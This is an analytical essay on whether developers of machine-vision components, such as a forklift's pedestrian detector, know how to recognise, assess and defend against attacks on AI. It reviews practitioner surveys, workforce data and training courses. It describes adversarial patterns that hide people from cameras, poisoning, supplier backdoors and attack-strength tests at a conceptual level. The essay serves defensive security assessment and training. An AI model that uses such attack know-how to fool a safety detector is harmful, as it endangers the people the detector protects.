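A developer who is aware of attacks has heard that they exist, for instance that a printed pattern can hide a person from a camera. One who understands them can explain how they work and what the attacker must control, and so knows that using the pattern requires no password. To assess a system, the data scientist must also develop patterns against version 8, or get someone else to do it, and judge from the failures how vulnerable the truck is. Defending the system means choosing a countermeasure, building it and showing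 that it still works against an attacker who knows about it.

People don't always reach these four levels in order. An embedded developer who insists on signed updates protects the truck from a tampered model, even if they have never heard of attacks on AI. But someone who has only heard of adversarial patterns can't judge whether 300 successful runs against patterns made by two students are reassuring.

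### Whom the researchers asked

In one of the earliest studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. All 28 organisations knew a process for secure software development like Microsoft's own, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity.

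Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) followed with an online survey, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Later papers put the number of participants at 72 or 83. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. The participants also drew their AI systems and marked where an attacker might strike. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, before their larger survey on what access attackers have to AI projects. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers they hired through a freelancing platform for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*.

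*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses 16 interviews and 86 survey answers from people who build software on other companies' pre-trained models, as the forklift maker does. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals and a trial of hacking exercises with students.

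None of these samples represents developers in general, and the participants in some of them probably know more about attacks than most developers do. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from an online community for a tool that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at their questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic was irrelevant to them. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of a large model-sharing platform and interviewed 13. Two multinational companies refused to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews after internal risk assessments, so that study covers only firms with fewer than 200 employees.

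### Awareness

Boenisch and colleagues presented participants with four attacks, namely evasion, poisoning, impersonation and inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model. Each came with a short explanation so that participants would recognise it even if they knew it by another name. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, reports that 24 per cent of the participants had heard of none of the four, although almost two thirds rated security as important or very important. There were so few participants that, even if the sample had been random, the true share could lie between about 14 and 34 per cent.

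Only 5 of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Before mentioning any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants an open question about the most pressing security challenges for AI. Participants named poisoning seven times, evasion three times, and ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times. In a later question, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5 per cent of security and 28.7 per cent of AI security.

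Gao and colleagues are much more optimistic. They conclude that developers are generally well aware of how AI can fail, and 87 per cent of their survey respondents called it very or extremely important to address malicious use. But the respondents rated almost everything as important. Even the lowest-rated concern averaged 4.21 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the ratings hardly distinguish people who know about an attack from people who simply agree that harm should be prevented. The survey also covered AI failures in general, including biased or invented answers. Its examples of malicious use were stealing training data and tricking a model into producing harmful content, which are not the attacks a person detector has to withstand.

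These results are compatible if most developers recognise an attack when someone describes it but far fewer think of one on their own. Thinking of attacks unprompted matters more in a threat analysis, because the team has no list to work from unless the process provides one. Most of the figures are at least four years old, and awareness has probably grown since. Developers can now ask an AI model to explain adversarial patches or write a first test, and none of these studies measured the effect of that help.

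### Understanding

Bieringer and colleagues found that their participants often confused attacks on AI with ordinary security. One, at a healthcare company, started reasoning about evasion, in which an attacker shows the model a misleading input, but ended up asking "which keys we use". Evasion doesn't require access to the company's computers. Another participant took a backdoor in a neural network to mean a malicious software module. The word has both meanings, so the questionnaire's wording contributed to the confusion. A forklift maker that made the same mistake would take a clean malware scan as proof that its supplier's model had no backdoor.

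Grosse and colleagues tested participants' understanding by adding an invented attack to the real ones. This attack supposedly used a pattern in the training data to delete the model after training. The participants as a group rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most didn't just tick boxes, but some reported high concern about it. Other answers also showed signs of confusion. Five participants referred to their training data when explaining why evasion was irrelevant to them, although evasion does not touch training data. Six considered evasion relevant but not a security issue, and one of them suggested it might be a case of overfitting, in which a model has learned its training examples too closely.

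Kumar and colleagues report that many security analysts mistakenly expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against manipulation. These analysts were used to traditional software, where they could reasonably assume that a library from a large company had gone through security testing. But a machine-learning library can pass such testing and still be used to train a detector that is vulnerable to manipulation.

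Developers who understand an attack but don't believe it will happen are harder to judge. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motivation or the ability. Their doubts may well be reasonable at a start-up that analyses sales data. When Grosse and colleagues asked why poisoning was irrelevant, the most common reason, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not reach the data. Their later survey supports this, since outsiders rarely had such access.

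The same reason was the most common one against evasion, with 11 mentions. It can be valid for a model that processes a company's own records, but it is wrong for the forklift, because anyone in the warehouse can put something in front of the camera. A data scientist who moves from an office system to a vehicle may therefore keep a belief that was correct for the office system.

### Concern and professional background

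Grosse and colleagues found that participants who reported knowledge of AI security were more concerned about individual attacks. Knowledge may create concern, or worried people may read up on the subject, so employers can't conclude from this finding that security training would make developers more concerned about attacks on AI.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that concern is linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. They ran six tests of their main question, one each for education and work experience in security, machine learning and privacy. With six tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four ($1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008. Only the p-value for privacy education (0.001) is below that, so neither of the results for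 security (0.017 and 0.035) passes the corrected threshold.

There is a more basic problem. The values are not p-values, as the one for security education shows. The 12 participants rated how relevant security is to machine learning:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education | 3 | 1 | 1 |

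If education had nothing to do with the answers, each of the 792 ways to pick seven of the 12 people as the educated ones would be equally likely. Exactly 28 of these produce the table above, and 28/792 is the 0.035 in the paper. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as unusual as the one observed, so it must also include the less likely tables:

$$p = \frac{28 + 21 + 7 + 1}{792} \approx 0.07.$$

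This is above even the uncorrected threshold. The same calculation on the other tables in the appendix gives 0.80 for security experience, 1.00 for machine learning experience, 0.43 for privacy experience, 0.07 for machine learning education and 0.73 for privacy education. The 0.001 reported for privacy education appears to be an error, since the formula printed beside it gives 0.177. So none of the six tests supports the claimed link.

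The direction of the answers doesn't fit the claim either. One of the seven people with security education called security extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without. In the table for machine learning education, three of the four people who had it gave that answer, compared with one of the eight who didn't. However, the appendix labels that table with a different question, so the table may not match the text's description. Besides, thinking that security is relevant to machine learning is not the same as being concerned about attacks.

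Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 people, many of them with ties to one university, and acknowledge that this is too few to generalise from. Eleven called security extremely or moderately relevant to machine learning, and five had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. The survey provides no evidence on which profession worries more about security.

### Assessing and defending one's own system

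The results are more consistent at the two higher levels. Mink and colleagues found that almost none of their 21 participants had tested a model against attack before release or even considered it. None reported monitoring a model for attacks in operation. If the 21 had been a random sample, the true share could still be up to about 13 per cent, so such monitoring would be uncommon but not necessarily absent. Several participants also overlooked weaknesses because they misunderstood the attacker, an example of poor understanding leading to a poor assessment.

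Kumar and colleagues had found much the same among organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One engineer did not expect any system to be immune to deception, but wanted to know what performance to expect, how the system might fail and what the worst outcome could be. A threat analysis should answer these questions, but the engineer had no way to answer them.

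Developers also have trouble recognising an attack afterwards. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 24 people said that someone had circumvented their AI. Five of them described an attack on the AI itself, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. One of the five reported that employees of a partner company, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. Two others reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning, but doubted that the errors were deliberately caused.

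There is more evidence of defence than of assessment, though much of the defence is unintentional. Participants in 13 of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 interviews mentioned some kind of protection, always including an ordinary measure such as passwords or encryption. In eight interviews, they also mentioned measures that make attacks on AI harder, but they had often introduced these for other reasons, such as having people check the model's results to improve quality. Such a defence lasts only as long as its other purpose. If the forklift maker employs two labelling contractors only to get cleaner data, a manager may drop one when the labels are good enough, without realising that this removes the protection against poisoning.

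The number of defences is also a poor measure of their quality. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, organisations reported more defences if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely or had used AI for longer. But participants chose from a list that included general items such as documentation and incident plans, so a company could report many defences without ever having tried to fool its own model.

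Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between what developers who reuse pre-trained models say matters and what they do. In the survey, 96 per cent of respondents called it very or extremely important to address risks in the data on which a model was originally trained. In the interviews, only 3 of the 16 participants described examining the content of datasets, and 5 described studying information about the model. The survey and interviews involved different people, and interviewees may follow practices they didn't mention, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, Gao and colleagues judge that developers' practices are often inadequate when they select a model, which is when a supplier's backdoor would enter the forklift maker's truck.

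### How far the evidence reaches machine builders

Few participants in these studies built anything that could injure people. Five of the studies give enough detail to look for the participants who came closest to building such things.

| Study | Participants | Closest to safety-critical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | 5 in health care |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | 3 at the same healthcare company |
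| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people | 18 in health care, 2 who mentioned autonomous vehicles |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | 1 who worked on detecting faulty car parts, alongside financial forecasts |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 interviewed, 86 surveyed | 2 interviewed and 8 surveyed, with safety-critical software |

The evidence is even weaker than these numbers suggest. Developers who work in health care do not necessarily build machines such as insulin pumps, and both of Gao and colleagues' safety-critical interviewees worked on software that processes language. Gao and colleagues set safety-critical fields aside because developers there already have to follow strict safety practices.

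Robot developers have answered questions about security, but not about attacks on trained models. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), covers surveys of several robotics communities, including one at a European robotics conference in 2020. In an older survey of this kind, 73 per cent of 52 respondents reportedly said they had invested too little in protecting their robots. This suggests many knew they had a problem, but it doesn't show whether they understood it. People who answer a survey on robot security are also likely to care about the subject already. Mayoral-Vilches has ties to Alias Robotics, a robot-security company that supported the research.

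No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure what automotive AI teams know about attacks. The interviews from this period on requirements for vehicle perception systems contain only a few remarks on security. Studies of medical, aviation or industrial teams may exist, but people do not usually cite them as evidence of the knowledge gap. The claim that machine builders know too little about attacks on AI is therefore partly an inference from developers of other products.

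One reason to doubt this inference is that people worry about the attacks their own product makes plausible. Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Poisoning got 10 votes and model theft came second with 6. Nobody chose physical attacks such as wearing a patterned jacket, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the organisations made cars or drones. (The votes add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so one figure is slightly off.) A team that builds a pedestrian detector would surely rank the attacks differently. Altered stop signs are also among the best-known examples in the field, and many people who work on vehicle cameras have probably heard of them.

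Machine builders also work in teams with more kinds of specialists. If 28.7 per cent of individuals know about AI security, and this knowledge is distributed independently among team members, about 82 per cent of five-person teams include at least one such person ($1 - 0.713^5$). If people overstate their knowledge and the true share is 15 per cent, the figure drops to 56 per cent. Such knowledge probably clusters in specialised companies, though, so some teams have several such people and many have none. It also helps only if the person who has it takes part in the threat analysis.

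Experience with ordinary security did not carry over to AI in Kumar and colleagues' sample. The organisations had a secure development process, and most worked in security-sensitive fields, but few could protect their models. Car makers have a comparable process, but the UN's list of threats to vehicles leaves out trained models. People with a background in safety can also be misled, because they are trained to treat a missed pedestrian as an accident and look for a random cause. Participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey often failed to separate accidents from attacks, and the replies about autonomous vehicles show that even people who work closely with the machine can find this hard.

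The inference is weak for awareness, where machine builders may be ahead of other developers. It is more plausible for understanding, because even well-educated people who knew machine learning well confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. It is strongest for assessment, because neither ordinary security work nor safety engineering teaches people to develop a pattern that fools their own detector, and the law does not yet require the forklift maker to learn this skill. For defence, machine builders have an advantage that the surveys could not measure. A safety engineer who adds a lidar monitor to guard against camera failures also protects the truck from many patterned jackets, even if nobody on the team has heard of them.

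The forklift maker can test what its own data scientist knows about attacks instead of relying on surveys of other companies' staff. It can give the data scientist a copy of version 8 and a week to make a printed pattern that stops the truck from detecting a dummy.

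## Whether the problem is a shortage of skills

If the data scientist can't make such a pattern in a week, the forklift maker has probably found a knowledge gap. It can pay for a course, hire someone who already has the skill, or bring in a consultancy for a few weeks. A skills shortage exists when employers cannot fill posts that need a given skill on the terms they offer. The maker has run into a shortage only if it advertises the post and nobody suitable accepts the salary.

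A company can lack AI security skills without struggling to hire specialists, or the reverse. If its managers see no need for AI security, it will have no vacancy, even though its developers may know nothing about the subject. Another company may employ two excellent specialists and spend a year looking for a third. Higher pay can end that search, but if the new specialist comes from a competitor, the industry has no more specialists than before.

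### What the workforce figures count

The largest recent survey is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces. In earlier years it estimated a "workforce gap" by subtracting the number of people working in security from the number participants said their organisations needed. This gap did not measure unfilled posts, because an organisation may say it needs ten people but have money for only six. ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025, saying that participants now considered missing skills more important than missing people.

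In the 2025 survey, 59 per cent of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. On the causes, 30 per cent said they could not find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said they could find the right people but not afford them. These answers overlap. A lack of budget is a different problem from a shortage of skills, because without the budget there is no post to fill.

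In ISC2's survey, 29 per cent of respondents in the car industry and 31 per cent in aerospace said their organisation had laid off security staff in the past year, compared with 24 per cent overall. These figures don't suggest that the car industry is short of security people in general, although a car maker can lay off some security staff while being unable to find others it needs.

AI topped ISC2's list of skills needs, at 41 per cent, but much of that need concerns using AI to defend networks. When ISC2 asked which AI skills the profession needs, 42 per cent chose using AI to detect and respond to threats and 35 per cent chose defending AI models from attack. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 54 per cent of organisations likewise named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for defence, rather than to securing AI systems.

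A more relevant figure from the Forum is that the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37 to 64 per cent within a year. Universities can't produce specialists that fast, so many organisations evidently had or could buy enough skill for some kind of assessment once they decided to do one. The assessment may have been only a questionnaire for the vendor, though.

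In October 2026, *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presented a survey by O'Reilly, which sells technical books and courses. Only 7 per cent of the 209 security professionals surveyed said they had no skills gap, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). But the skill respondents most often wanted was getting more out of the AI tools they already had, and only 11 per cent worried about prompt injection. The survey therefore does not show that the other 93 per cent lack knowledge of attacks on AI.

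Singapore's Cyber Security Agency commissioned a survey of 1,000 organisations, carried out in August and September 2026. Respondents rated business judgement the most important capability for security staff over the next three years, according to The Straits Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*. AI skills came third, mainly for detecting attackers who use AI. The agency also wants defenders to be able to notice when someone has manipulated an AI system, which is closer to what the forklift maker needs.

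Vendors' surveys give more dramatic results. Pentera, which sells security testing, surveyed 300 US security leaders. Half named a lack of internal expertise as a main obstacle to securing AI, and only 17 per cent named budget, according to The Hacker News' *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (2026), an article by a Pentera director. But an organisation may lack expertise because it hasn't budgeted for the salaries. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of organisations consider their teams' skills inadequate, and presents this as a bigger problem than headcount. SANS has a commercial interest in that claim, because it sells training, which can improve existing staff but can't fill an empty post, though the claim may still be right.

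Job adverts provide evidence that doesn't depend on opinion. CyberSN, a staffing firm, counted 235,786 US adverts for security jobs from January to September 2026, 26.4 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) notes that 2025 was unusually strong and that the drop from 2024 was only about 4 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that adverts for AI security engineers grew by 268 per cent over the past year. They still number about 2,400, or 1 per cent of the total.

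Demand for these engineers is therefore growing fast from a very low level, but that alone doesn't show a shortage. There is a shortage if half of the 2,400 posts are still open after nine months despite rising pay, whereas the labour market is working well if employers fill them within a month. CyberSN's count doesn't include how long posts stay open or what they pay. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that even ISC2's chief executive considers hiring needs in this field uncertain, although ISC2 is preparing a certification in AI security and would benefit from high demand.

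All these surveys cover security staff, few of whom build machines. The person who trains a forklift's detector is usually a data scientist. People who can attack and harden such a detector are plausibly scarce, but the surveys don't show this. There is better evidence that existing developers lack the necessary knowledge.

### The argument for training

People who recommend training as the answer usually rely on an argument like this:

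1. Developers of AI components lack knowledge of AI security.
2. This lack is why the components are insecure.
3. Training would supply the knowledge.
4. So training is the remedy.

The first premise is fairly well supported for developers in general, especially on testing their own models, but less well supported for machine builders. The second could mean that lack of knowledge is one of several causes, or, more strongly, that removing it would be enough to make most components secure. The conclusion depends on something close to the stronger meaning. The third premise depends on what courses achieve.

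A small model illustrates the difference. Suppose a team builds a working defence only if it knows about the attack (probability $k$), somebody has the responsibility and time to act ($r$), and a defence exists that suits the product ($d$). If these conditions are independent, the probability of a working defence is

$$P = k \cdot r \cdot d.$$

If $k$ and $r$ are both 0.3 and $d$ is 0.5, $P$ is 4.5 per cent. Training that raises $k$ to 0.9 triples $P$ to 13.5 per cent, but more than 86 per cent of teams still have no working defence. Raising $r$ to 0.9 instead has the same effect, and raising both to 0.9 increases $P$ to about 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that lack of knowledge can cause insecurity even if training alone achieves little.

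The conditions probably aren't independent. A team that has to secure its model will look for the knowledge it needs, so a higher $r$ also tends to raise $k$. It is less clear that a higher $k$ raises $r$, because a developer who comes back from a course still has the same deadlines.

### What 21 practitioners described

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people to find out why companies don't defend their machine learning models. They didn't mention security when recruiting, and waited to see whether participants would bring it up. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one participant had implemented a defence. The obstacles fell into three groups.

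| Barrier | What participants described | Would a course help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Projects, employers and most degrees did not require the topic, and few colleagues knew about it | Yes, if the employer allows time for it |
| Assessment | Tests covered accuracy and odd inputs, and some participants misjudged what an attacker needs | Yes, largely |
| Implementation | Nobody was responsible, teams worked apart, time and money were short, and ready-made defences were hard to find | Only with finding defences |

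The assessment barrier is the best support for the second premise. One participant believed that evasion required first breaking into the company's servers, even though the company let outsiders query its models over the internet. Another thought that the ordinary security team would stop any attack before it reached the model. Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and examples of attacks, but some of the same misunderstandings came up again. A detailed discussion resolved them, so at least some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply.

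More knowledge would help less with implementation. One participant said that projects left neither time nor energy for security defences. Another, who worked on government finance, expected a bank to reject any loss of accuracy because it would cost money. A third estimated that adequate defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. This estimate is also modest evidence of a real shortage, since one would expect scarce specialists to be highly paid.

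The exposure barrier further complicates the argument, because participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, and hardly anyone required them to learn about attacks. If so, their ignorance results partly from their employers' lack of interest, and a course would give them knowledge they have little reason to use.

However, participants' answers about implementation were often hypothetical. Many had only just learned about these attacks when the interviewers asked what would stop them from defending a model. Someone who has never tried to defend a model can't really know whether time, accuracy or their own ability would have been the problem. Mink and colleagues wanted to identify the barriers and did not try to measure how common each one is, so the interviews can't show which barrier matters most.

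### Whether knowledge changes a system's exposure

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and tested whether seven characteristics of the participants and their companies, including knowledge of AI security, correlated with eight properties of their AI projects. The properties included whether outsiders could reach the training data, the model or its outputs, and how many queries the model allowed. Knowledge of AI security did not correlate significantly with any of the eight, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that it did not influence how exposed the systems in their sample were.

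The conclusion is slightly too strong. With 200 to 271 answers and a correction for 56 comparisons, only correlations stronger than about 0.2 count as significant. The analysis may therefore have missed a weak influence, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

A more serious limitation is that a system can be open to outsiders and still be well defended. The forklift's camera has to view the warehouse, however skilled its designers are. A specialist in adversarial patterns could make it rarer for a pattern to stop the truck from braking, but the survey did not measure anything comparable. Grosse and colleagues themselves suggest that access may depend on the business model, the application or the industry.

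Knowledge may matter where developers have more choice. Participants who knew more about AI in general tended to take less of their training data from public sources (a correlation of -0.23), which reduces one opportunity for poisoning. Companies with more mature AI projects did the same, so the correlation may reflect the kind of company rather than the individual's knowledge.

The study is therefore good evidence that informing developers won't lead them to restrict access to their systems, but weak evidence on whether informed developers build more robust ones. Grosse and colleagues infer that regulation is needed to make AI systems more secure. There may be other reasons to think so, but these correlations don't establish it.

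### Where the gap may come from

The best-documented explanation for the knowledge gap is that AI and security are taught separately. Only a few participants in Mink and colleagues' study had come across attacks on AI at university, all in master's programmes. Three had taken courses that covered the topic, but none could describe a concrete defence. Company training dealt with passwords and phishing. In 2023, Mink and colleagues knew of no course on the subject on two of the largest online learning platforms, although this may have changed. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the participants had taught themselves many other things from blogs, forums and open-source code.

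Some participants may not have bothered with attacks on AI because they had never seen one. A participant who worked for a defence intelligence agency said the team saw such attacks "all the time" and insisted on security requirements even when clients didn't ask for them. But the participant also had colleagues who specialised in securing machine learning, so their knowledge, rather than the team's experience of attacks, may explain this. Another participant had worked on radar for a defence contractor and still considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields, so working for a military customer isn't enough to make someone connect the two. The earlier survey of 139 practitioners is better evidence that experience matters, because organisations whose AI had been circumvented reported more defences.

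Developers may now encounter attacks on AI more often. In ISC2's survey, 11 per cent of participants reported data poisoning in the past year and 9 per cent reported model theft. These figures may include ordinary attacks, which practitioners in the earlier survey often counted as attacks on AI.

Other developers see no reward for security work, because people notice when it delays a release but not when it prevents an attack. It is also often unclear who is responsible for preventing attacks. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants assigned this to the security team, web developers or the company's owner. Three years later, the problem persists even among security professionals. Zeltser and his co-author asked more than 300 of them how their organisations secure AI. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* says that one in eight reported that several leaders shared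 accountability without a primary owner, and another one in eight that their organisation had not settled who was accountable. This is decent evidence that responsibility is often unclear, but Zeltser does not show that clear responsibility leads to safer models.

There is less evidence that developers think about how to make a product work but not about how to make it fail. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked on detecting faulty car parts, encouraged colleagues to think like attackers by promising them a treat if they could break a new model. But people who try whatever inputs come to mind are unlikely to find a pattern that an attacker would calculate from the model's parameters. This team seems to have lacked a method, which a course could teach, more than the right attitude.

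The last explanation is that securing an AI component in a machine takes three disciplines (machine learning, security and functional safety) that one person rarely masters. Mink and colleagues provide evidence of a divide between the first two. One participant said that the data scientists and the security team lived in "two different sets of worlds". Data scientists often didn't know how others had collected the data they used, and a data engineer didn't know what the models would do with it. Each team may therefore see only one part of a backdoor attack.

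The interviews did not cover functional safety. The seven safety-modelling researchers who assessed the attack-tree tool SAFT-GT knew more about safety than about security, which is slight evidence that few people combine skills in AI, security and safety. That seems likely, but nobody in these studies counted such people. The forklift maker doesn't need one if its data scientist, security engineer and safety engineer work on the threat analysis together.

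### Telling lack of knowledge from lack of incentive

The data scientist's week with version 8 can help show whether the maker is short of skills. If the data scientist fails despite having the time and a clear task, knowledge is probably missing, although a week may also be too short. If the data scientist succeeds, the maker should ask why nobody had tried before, which may be because no manager had set aside a week for it.

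An experiment with many development teams would give a better answer. Some teams would get instruction in attacking and defending detectors. Others would get a rule against releasing a detector until it withstands patterns from an independent team. A third group would get both, and a fourth neither. The researchers would measure how often new patterns hide a dummy from each team's detector, because a quiz would show only whether the instruction had raised the teams' knowledge.

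| Group | If knowledge is what is missing | If incentive is what is missing | If workable defences are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No change | No change | No change |
| Instruction only | Fewer failures | Little change | Little change |
| Release rule only | Little change at first | Fewer failures | Little change |
| Both | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Little change |

If teams lack both the knowledge and a reason to acquire it, only the third group, which has both, should improve much. The teams with only the release rule also need watching over time, because the rule gives them a reason to learn. If they teach themselves what they need within a few weeks, the knowledge was already available and they had lacked a reason to acquire it. If they work hard for months without improving while the teams with both improve, lack of knowledge was the obstacle.

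The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will work as a rough version of the release rule, because it gives makers a reason to resist attacks without teaching their developers how. Researchers could buy trucks made before and after that date and put the same effort into testing each. The comparison will be imperfect, because new standards and guidance will also spread knowledge, and makers may add a lidar monitor instead of improving the detector. But if makers start advertising for people who can attack a detector, and the posts stay open for months despite rising salaries, that will be much better evidence of a skills shortage than any of the current surveys provide.

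## Training in AI security and what it has been shown to achieve

Suppose the data scientist fails to fool version 8, and the forklift maker decides to pay for training. A single course for everyone would waste much of the team's time, because the person who collects the images and the person who loads the finished model make different decisions and face different attacks.

The maker must also decide how deep each person's knowledge should go. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Literacy*, propose a scale for schools that also suits a company, because it depends on what a learner can do without help. A novice recognises that a small change to the input can break a model. An apprentice can carry out an attack and apply a defence. A practitioner can test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and reports which attack produced the result. Yocam and colleagues collected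 no data from learners, so the scale is only a proposal.

| Role | Attacks to recognise | Decisions | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Poisoning, backdoors, evasion | Which images to accept, how to train the model | Apprentice |
| Embedded developer | Tampered updates, model theft, malicious code in model files | How the truck checks, stores and loads a model | Novice |
| Safety engineer | Evasion, objects that deceive two sensors at once | What the safety monitor must catch, which tests to repeat | Novice |
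| Security engineer | All of these, and prompt injection if a language model plans routes | Risk ratings, requirements, approval of suppliers | Apprentice |
| Attack tester | Evasion, backdoors | Which attacks to try and when to stop | Practitioner |
| Manager | The main classes, in outline | Budgets, release dates, which risks to accept | Novice |

The last column refers only to attacks on trained models. The embedded developer still has to be an expert on digital signatures.

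The step from apprentice to practitioner matters because a tester's skill can change the result of a test. Yocam and colleagues attacked small image classifiers that correctly labelled 79.3 per cent of ordinary images. When they changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, a simple one-step attack reduced accuracy to 19.7 per cent, and a ten-step attack reduced it to 8.1 per cent. A tester who knew only the one-step attack would have reported more than twice the accuracy that remained under the ten-step attack.

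### Courses, certificates and frameworks

Universities have begun to teach AI security. *Designing SecureAI Curriculum for National Security Needs* (2026), for example, describes a programme at the Illinois Institute of Technology. But graduates often lack basic software security skills too. *Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) reports that even the most reputable universities teach surprisingly little secure coding, and that lecturers routinely use insecure functions in their examples. New degree courses also don't train the people who already build machines such as forklifts.

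Professional certificates are quicker to obtain. SANS matches its AI security training to six certificates that require an exam. It says one is for engineers who secure generative AI applications and another is for people who automate security teams' work. Neither description fits someone who has to attack a camera-based person detector, so a machine maker that hires by certificate should read the syllabus first.

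In the United States, employers and course designers can consult the NICE Framework, NIST's catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills that cybersecurity work requires. AI security is one of its "competency areas". Version 2.0.0, as CISA reproduces it, defined this area as the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks, contain it where it is used, and reduce the threat from malicious AI or malicious users. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) redefined it as the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely. It also added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, which is an advance because the area previously had only a title and a description. But the new description, read alone, would fit a course on the safe use of chatbots.

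The framework also has "work roles", which list the tasks of a type of job. NIST's *Change Logs* show that it has had a role for operational technology security engineers since March 2025, but it includes AI security only as a competency area. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), the April 2026 update, added a role for supply-chain risk but none for AI security. The forklift maker can use the framework to check a syllabus, but it will have to write the attack tester's job description itself.

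People who run a machine need different training from people who build it. In its guidance for industrial plants, CISA warns that staff may misinterpret AI outputs or be unable to troubleshoot a malfunctioning AI system. It recommends teaching them AI fundamentals and threat modelling, and having them practise checking AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. They should also know how to respond to a wrong output, with responsibilities set out in written procedures. If a model classifies a shaking pump as healthy, the operator needs to be able to notice the error and have the authority to stop the pump. CISA reports no evaluation of such training.

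### The SecureAI workshops

*SecureAI* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2026) describes a course that comes close to what the data scientist needs, a series of evening workshops held in Chicago for people who work with AI. Each session combined an hour of talks with an hour of practical work. In one exercise, participants attacked a model they had full access to, then defended it with adversarial training. Three of the original twelve sessions covered privacy, fairness and transparency, which are less relevant to the safe braking of a forklift.

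| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 12 sessions, May to October 2024 | 6 weekly sessions, January and February 2025 |
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Finished | 5 | 11 |
| Took the test before the course | No results reported | 19 |
| Took the test afterwards | 2 | 5 |
| Result | Both answered 24 of 30 questions correctly | Average score on AI security rose from 20 to 56 per cent |

Nazari and colleagues give the number of participants as 78 in the abstract, but the enrolment figures add up to 56, and they do not explain the difference. Neither run had a comparison group.

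The rise from 20 to 56 per cent looks impressive, but it compares 19 people at the start with the five who took the test at the end. Those five answered 14, 12, 7, 6 and 3 of the 15 questions correctly, or 42 in total. An average of 20 per cent among 19 people means 57 correct answers in total. So the five could have had exactly the same scores before the course, with the other 14 people sharing the remaining 15 correct answers:

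$$\frac{42 + 15}{19 \times 15} = 0.20.$$

The averages, including the published median of 13 per cent, would look the same if nobody had learned anything and the weaker participants had left. That is an extreme case, and some of the five probably did learn something. Comparing each person's two scores would have shown how much.

Scores on basic cybersecurity rose from 73 to 85 per cent, but the first test had 15 questions on the subject and the second had seven, so the tests may not have been equally hard.

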